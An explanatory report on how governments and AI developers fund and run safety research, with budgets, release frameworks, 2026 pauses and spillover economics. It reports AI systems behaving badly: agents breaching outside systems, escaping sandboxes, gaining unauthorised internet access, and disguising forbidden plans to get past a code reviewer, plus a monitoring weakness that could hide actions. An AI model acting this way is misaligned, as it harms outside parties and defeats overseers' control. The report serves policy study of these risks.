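# Government-funded and company-led AI safety research: whether both should run programmes, and how joint ones are built

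## Who does AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. A single frontier model can write software, answer a chemistry question and carry out a long task on a computer. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as developers, and they study the safety of their own models. Since 2023 governments have set up institutes and grant funds for similar work, and developers help pay for some of this work.

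Developers train a model on very large amounts of data and correct it with further training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They therefore don't fully know what they have made until they study it, and safety research starts from this problem. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or limit the damage when a model goes wrong, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

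An incident from July 2026 illustrates the difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that, during a test, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators try to establish in advance whether a model can break into systems like these. Safeguard engineers work on the barriers around the test and on monitors that could halt the attempt. Alignment researchers try to find out why a model with that ability used it on an outside company, and how to train one that would not.

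Different kinds of AI safety research overlap in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists alignment, safeguards and control among its research areas. Control is the problem of overseeing a system even if it is somewhat misaligned. AISI also studies whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. This work uses evaluation methods, but its results matter most to people working on alignment.

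### Funding research, doing it and enforcing rules

Governments can fund safety research through grants to universities, non-profits and firms, and they can carry it out with their own staff. They can also enforce rules, which requires the power to block a product or penalise a company. These activities are separate, but one agency may combine them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, gives the example of the US road-safety regulator, which crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

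The public bodies that test frontier models have no such power. AISI cannot police anyone, and its relations with developers are voluntary, as a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint pointed out in September 2026. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Both are safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate frontier models and do or fund safety research. Both depend on pre-deployment access, a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before release.

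AISI does research, with more than 100 technical staff, and also funds it. Its 2025 Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) promised to prioritise proposals that would not go ahead without the money, which matters because companies are already spending in this field.

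The debate over public programmes is about who should fund and carry out AI safety research. Enforcement comes up mainly in the proposal that governments should require developers to pay for this research instead of funding it through taxes.

### The payers

Safety research is a company programme if a developer carries it out or pays for it, and a public programme if a government does. The most visible company programmes are run by developers' own research teams, but developers also give grants to universities and supply model credits, which are free use of their AI models. Philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences also make grants.

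Joint funds pool money or other resources from several of these payers. The main example is the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for alignment research. The AI Security Institute lists itself among the backers, along with its Canadian and Australian counterparts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies and investors. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million, and in some cases more.

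The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is a non-profit that makes grants and also controls OpenAI the company, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) explains. It holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation and the company. Its giving is legally philanthropy, but on any question about independence the Foundation belongs much nearer to the developers than Schmidt Sciences does, because how much it can give depends on OpenAI's value.

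Two separate $1 billion pledges are also easy to confuse. The Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026. In September the company committed $1 billion of its own to cyberdefence, as AI tools, training and technical help for the operators of essential services. The company's commitment goes mostly to protecting other people's systems, and little of it looks like safety research in the sense above.

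### From 2023 to late 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, but dissolved it within a year. In November 2023 the UK founded its AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the American institute.

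OpenAI's non-profit gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In June, the US government renamed its institute CAISI. The same month, the British government's Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July.

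OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health research and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026, it pledged to spend $1 billion within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment critical but only one part of the problem, alongside independent research, public infrastructure and coordination within the industry.

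In July 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported, and AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. On 24 October, after security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised AISI more money, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The increase was £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget four days later confirmed it and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

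Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By November the centre had a new name, CAISSI, but no permanent leader.

### The sums

AISI's core budget comes from the spending plan that DSIT published in October 2025, when the institute was still part of the department.

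| Programme | Sum | Kind | Period | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, core funding | £66m, then £60m a year | Budget | 2025/26, then 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT, October 2025 |
| AISI, extra funding | £120m | Budget | Unspecified | HM Treasury, October 2026 |
| CAISSI | $10m a year | Budget | Fiscal 2026, renewed yearly | FedScoop, July 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | Pledges from several backers | Unspecified | AI Security Institute, undated |
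| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200m | Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | Unspecified | HM Treasury, October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130m | Pledge (grants in preparation) | Unspecified | Zaremba, 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $1bn | Pledge | One year from March 2026 | WTOP News, March 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience and life sciences | $25bn | Pledge | No end date | WTOP News, March 2026 |

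The Spending Review's £240 million is the total of the four years at £60 million, so adding these rows up would count the same money twice. On these plans, AISI's core funding falls slightly after 2025/26, even before accounting for inflation. DSIT cautions that its figures are a guide and may not match actual government spending.

The extra £120 million equals two years of that core budget. The Treasury has not said over what period the money would be spent. It would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, or triple the budget for one year if spent all at once.

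AISI publishes the Alignment Project's total funding and a list of its backers, but not how much each gave, so the public share is unknown. Some of the £27 million may already be part of AISI's own budget, in which case it appears in the table twice.

Developers set the price of their own credits, and supplying them probably costs less than their face value, since the price of using a model normally covers more than the computing. Credits can also be used only on the models of the company that gives them. The £200 million in credits here will support a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, which is only loosely research into the safety of frontier models. The sum still shows how large a contribution in kind can be, since its face value is twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the laboratory.

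The Foundation's figures are the largest and least specific. Its $25 billion covers life sciences and AI resilience, with no division between them. Zaremba names four initial areas of AI resilience: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Alignment research and evaluation fall under model safety, but he does not say how much of the $130 million will go to it.

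CAISI's annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press, although most of the leading developers are American. A bill before the House of Representatives would double CAISI's budget to $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors the bill, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

Developers' spending on their own safety research may be the largest sum, but Zaremba, DSIT and the Treasury give no audited figure for any developer, and it is unclear whether one exists. Zaremba says that AI companies invest substantial resources in model safety, without giving a number. Companies plausibly outspend governments on this work by a wide margin, but any ratio is an estimate. The spending is hard to measure partly because safety research is hard to separate from product development. A team that trains a model to follow instructions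 more reliably is both improving the product and doing alignment research, and an accountant could book its salaries under either.

### Three questions about running both

A developer has good reason to pay for research that makes its own models safer to sell, and less reason to pay for research that benefits its rivals or the public. Economists call benefits to people who didn't pay for them spillovers, and these are the standard argument for public research money. The standard worry is crowding out, where public money leads private bodies to spend less than they otherwise would. Sometimes it leads them to spend more, which is called crowding in. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending in the UK draws in £2 of private research spending on average. But that average covers all of British science and technology, and it may not hold for AI safety, where the private funders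 are some of the richest companies in the world and started work before the government did.

Company and government researchers both face pressures that could compromise their independence. Company researchers study products that their employer wants to sell. AISI's staff need developers' permission to test a model before release, and many used to work for those developers. CAISI's staff answer to an administration with its own views about the industry. Both public bodies risk capture, in which they come to serve those they are meant to examine. Joint funds create a conflict of interest in the funding itself, because OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for research that may find fault with their models.

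AISI and the developers test the same models, often in the same weeks before a release, and recruit from the same small group of specialists. This repetition is worth paying for if the government's testers catch faults that the developer missed, but if they only reproduce what the developer already knew, the public gets very little beyond reassurance. There is some evidence that AISI does catch such faults. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

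## How company safety programmes work

In a developer's safety programme, researchers work on each model while the company builds it. They study versions that nobody outside the company can use, change how the company trains the model, test it before release and publish some of the results. The company decides, under a policy it wrote itself, whether to release the model.

### What goes in

Training a frontier model produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. Researchers can use these to work out when a fault appeared. They also use training records, which show what data the model learned from and how the company scored its answers. Customers normally don't get the checkpoints or the training records. They can send requests to the finished model and read its replies, but they can't go back to an earlier stage and train it differently.

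The other inputs are computing power and staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so the latest move involves about 2 per cent of its workforce, roughly as many people as AISI's whole technical staff.

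When OpenAI announced a gift to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it claimed to be uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also conceded that developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and said it wants independent teams to take on conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work. One reason it gave is that the field will need ideas that don't depend on today's main methods if those methods stop working on more capable models.

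Companies sometimes give invited outsiders more access. Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, see test scores for unreleased models and interview Anthropic researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company then redacted a lot of METR's report, which makes the work harder for others to check.

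### Safety work during training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. The company next trains it on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Safety researchers can intervene at each stage. Mathur reports that Anthropic is changing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. Before adopting a major new algorithm, the company also assesses whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

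Reinforcement learning needs particular care because a model can learn to score well without doing what the company wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat on a coding exercise may also cheat elsewhere, so the people who design the exercises are doing safety work, whatever their job title.

Developers also monitor what models do while training and testing them. OpenAI's newer tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen and calls in a human.

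A company can do all this and still miss a serious fault. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models took unauthorised actions against outside systems, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Its investigators couldn't find a single root cause. Anthropic already had the checkpoints, records and staff, but nobody had thought to test for this behaviour. It has since added such tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which a model has to stop or break the rules.

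### How a framework decides on release

Developers write down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's document is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Before a release, the company tests the model against the thresholds in its framework and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It publishes the main results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

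The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met this threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

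In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic can change the thresholds too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of two, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A Risk Report is broader than a system card and also covers unreleased models. In this one, Anthropic supports its case with numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The public version is redacted.

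Anthropic also sets itself research goals with deadlines. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027, which was to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed it, which is rare in a corporate promise, but the company ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

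### Automating the research

A developer with plenty of computing power could enlarge its safety programme by having AI models do some of the research. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

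For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model that anyone can download. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, write it up and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

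share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they had to make progress on all of them. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, measured by tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

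The agents found improvements for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, these closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A full run with five agents costs less than $1,000, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

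Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The humans submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could adjust their methods over roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of that many noisy results also overstates how well the agents did. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, which is common for first attempts under such a strict scoring rule. A fairer test would give the humans their scores and a second week. In a separate comparison, though, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the humans' ideas seem to have added little to what the agents could come up with themselves.

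Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. In its summary, Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This overstates the result, because the agent trained the model against the same audit used to grade it, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

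The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by luck, but in some, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future agents might.

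The larger limit is that all ten faults already have benchmarks, which let an agent tell whether it is making progress. An agent has no such measure when a fault is new or very rare. The researchers also didn't check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about research that people can't easily check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work there with errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, and the developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

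Outsiders could repeat most of this study because the small models are public and Anthropic has released the code, but only Anthropic could run the experiment on the Opus checkpoint.

### Promises that the company enforces itself

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had set no yearly milestones, so outsiders couldn't track whether it was keeping its promise, and they learned of a problem only when Leike resigned.

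The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main justification was a collective action problem: the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world safer.

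That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally when Anthropic first made the pledge. By 2026, Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that only statements of intent remain and that outsiders must now choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. He still preferred an open retreat to pretending that the commitments worked.

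Anthropic has an internal check on its management in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this route to win a dispute over whether to delay a model for extra tests. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has increased the pressure against any such delay, since investors now watch the share price daily.

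### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped work on safety grounds several times in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic then disclosed a pause in some of its own training. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

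In September OpenAI stopped training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

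OpenAI alone decided that 11 days was enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

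On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic says this latest delay didn't follow an incident. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

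Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products in the meantime, including new Claude models in September and early November. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, so the author believes it did postpone something. Securities law gives investors some protection against an invented delay, but it doesn't address whether six weeks is long enough to make the next model safe.

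According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. This hold is easier to check than the training delay, because customers can see whether a new model is on sale, though they cannot see when Anthropic would otherwise have released it.

Anthropic's delay came nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause, so a company can evidently stop without a written pledge. The pledge would have mattered in a case where the leadership wanted to carry on but the policy required a pause. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the 2026 pauses was such a case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. Under his plan, regulators could block a release, or even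 training, if they found the risk unacceptable.

### What developers pay for outside their walls

Developers also fund researchers they don't employ. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives fellows a monthly stipend, a mentor, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models. In return, they should produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. They don't get access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026), so they can't study the checkpoints and training records that give in-house teams their advantage.

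Anthropic runs a similar fellowship, and one of its fellows led its automation study. That study used an unreleased checkpoint, so a fellowship can bring an outsider into work that depends on internal material. Fellows typically have no direct authority over product releases, and OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would influence its products, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*.

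The grants are small by the companies' standards. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners. It has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In August 2026, OpenAI awarded 14 policy grants worth $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in model credits. More than 400 people and organisations applied. Most of the projects listed in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) concern subjects such as tax, jobs and energy. One of the few on AI safety will develop warning signs and response plans for AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

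The OpenAI Foundation could spend far more. According to Zaremba, its model-safety work aims to support independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research that benefits the whole field. The first two would give outsiders some way to check developers' claims. The Foundation hadn't named any recipients when Zaremba set out these plans.

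## Which safety research companies leave undone

A developer that publishes a better way to test its models pays the whole cost, while its rivals and their customers share the benefit. Economists have argued since the 1950s that such spillovers lead companies to do too little research.

### Knowledge as a public good

Knowledge is nonrival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes an old comparison with a candle, which can light another without growing dimmer. Knowledge is also hard to keep from others. Economists call something with both properties a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

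Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explains why companies leave some research undone. Copying knowledge costs almost nothing, so ideally everyone who could use it would get it free, but a company that gives its results away can't recover what it spent on them. If it charges for them, fewer people use them. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay.

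Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal for its heat resistance, but it would hardly let them charge the next inventor, who hears of the result and tests related metals. Employees also take what they know to their next job. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research. Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies would have to finance research if society was to get enough of it.

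Arrow also thought that companies avoid research because it is risky. They can't fully insure against failure, since the insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. This applies less to AI developers. He noted that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, and the leading developers have the money to do that.

Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. He preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were more used to publishing their findings in full. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of this but now found the "market failure" explanation incomplete, because it explains why companies do some research badly but not who would do it well.

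Governments can also strengthen property rights so that inventors keep more of the benefit. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, list this and research subsidies as the two basic tools. Stronger property rights suit AI safety poorly, because a safety technique does the most good when every developer adopts it, and a patent would discourage adoption.

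Terence Kealey argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without government support, according to *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. The Cato Institute (2020) attacks the "linear model" behind postwar American science funding, in which government money produces science, science produces technology and technology produces growth. It argues that the evidence didn't support this model even in 1945. This is a serious objection to funding research for growth, but it has less force against AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm to people who may not be anyone's customers.

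### When a company will pay

Suppose a research project costs C and is worth V to everyone affected by it, including the company. The company captures a share s of that value, through higher sales or lower costs. It will fund the project if sV is greater than C. Society gains whenever V is greater than C. Public money is therefore useful for projects in between:

sV < C < V

Suppose a technique that stops a developer's model from making coding mistakes costs £10 million to develop and is worth £50 million in total. Customers pay more for a model that writes better code, so the developer captures 60 per cent of the value, or £30 million. It makes a £20 million profit and needs no grant.

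A study of whether chatbots from all the main companies make lonely teenagers more isolated might cost £10 million and be worth £50 million, but most of the benefit would go to teenagers, parents, schools and rival companies. A single developer would receive 3 per cent of the benefit, or £1.5 million, so it would lose £8.5 million by paying for the study. If nobody funded it, society would miss out on a net benefit of £40 million.

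The developer needs a share of at least 20 per cent to break even on either project. For the second, its share could be negative, because it would lose customers if the research found that its chatbot harms teenagers.

The rule is hard to apply because a funder has to guess V, and the company knows more about s than the funder does. A company that wants a subsidy has reason to claim that it would never pay for the work itself. The British government has tried to find projects in the right range by promising to prioritise Challenge Fund proposals that wouldn't otherwise go ahead. A grant for the coding technique would risk crowding out the developer's own money.

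For research in general, the gap between private and social value is large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated it from about two decades of data on US companies. A company's research can help other firms by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers. The economists could separate these effects because some pairs of companies are close in technology but distant in the market, or the reverse. They measured closeness in technology by the fields in which companies held patents, and closeness in the market by the industries in which they sold. The economists also used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research to check that the research itself was causing the effects.

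The estimated return on company research is about 55 per cent to society and about 21 per cent to the company, so the average company captured very roughly two-fifths of the value of its research. These figures cover many industries before modern AI existed, and they measure extra output at companies. They leave out most of what safety research is for, such as preventing cyber-attacks. A developer probably captures less than two-fifths of the value when it researches public harms, and more when it researches the reliability of its own products. The estimate also doesn't show whether governments choose projects well, because it concerns research by companies.

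### What company papers cover

If the rule is right, developers should publish more research on faults that annoy their customers than on harm to everyone else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas of risk. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

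Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Other researchers also cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than that of any of the six universities. But the companies' most influential safety work was on alignment and testing, most of it before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities.

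The eight areas of risk appeared in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The last column below shows the university count divided by the company count.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
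| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| *All generative AI papers* | *1,527* | *3,578* | *2.3* |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |

Companies are underrepresented in any area with a ratio above 2.3. The ends of the table fit the funding rule well. Companies published almost as much as universities on factual and coding errors, which make a product worse for the people who pay for it. They published far less on misinformation, where the victims are often not customers. The middle of the table fits less well, because companies published slightly more than their share of the research on audits, which helps outsiders check companies' claims. Some counts are so small that one or two papers would change the ratio.

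The search words limit what the table shows. "Reward-hacking" counts as a behavioural risk, for example, and the search would miss a paper on medical advice that never mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers report many of their tests. The count stops in March 2025, before the security incidents and pauses of 2026.

A company may also study a harm without publishing anything. The count then understates the research, but outsiders still can't use the unpublished work, which is the waste Arrow described. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest decline at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

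Besides profit, Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on a philosophy, common among people who founded or joined these companies, that puts rare catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. If they are right, conviction leads developers to do some research that the funding rule predicts they would skip. Preventing a catastrophe years from now benefits everyone and earns a company little today, yet alignment is among the subjects companies publish on most. A government that cares mainly about catastrophe would therefore find a smaller gap in company research than one worried about misinformation or medical advice.

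The universities' 6 per cent is also low. Companies hold the records of what users ask and how models reply, and most academics can't see them. A grant to study the harm done by chatbots would pay for researchers but wouldn't give them access to this data.

### Whether customers already pay for safety

The simplest objection to public funding is that developers already have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because unreliable models sell badly. A bank won't buy a model that invents account balances, and a software company won't keep one that deletes its files. The companies' work on factual and coding errors supports this argument.

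Customers can only reward safety they notice. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations won't affect most buying decisions, even if that one conversation helps someone make a weapon. Customers may also like a fault. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can be popular while giving worse advice. Buyers also have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to criminals who attack somebody else.

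Developers can profit from a reputation for safety, so they fund more kinds of safety research than they otherwise would. But that reputation depends on what outsiders can find out, so it gives companies the least reason to investigate harms that nobody else is measuring.

### Sharing the bill with rivals

Companies could fund more research by splitting its cost. In the example above, no developer that captured only 6 per cent of a project's value would pay for it alone, but five of them together would capture 30 per cent and could afford it. Research on jailbreaks might work like this, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

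AI companies already cooperate on safety to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. That year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, also announced an agreement to share safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the public knows very little about how the agreement works. He suggests that developers could go further by reporting near-misses to each other, pooling computing power for safety work or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

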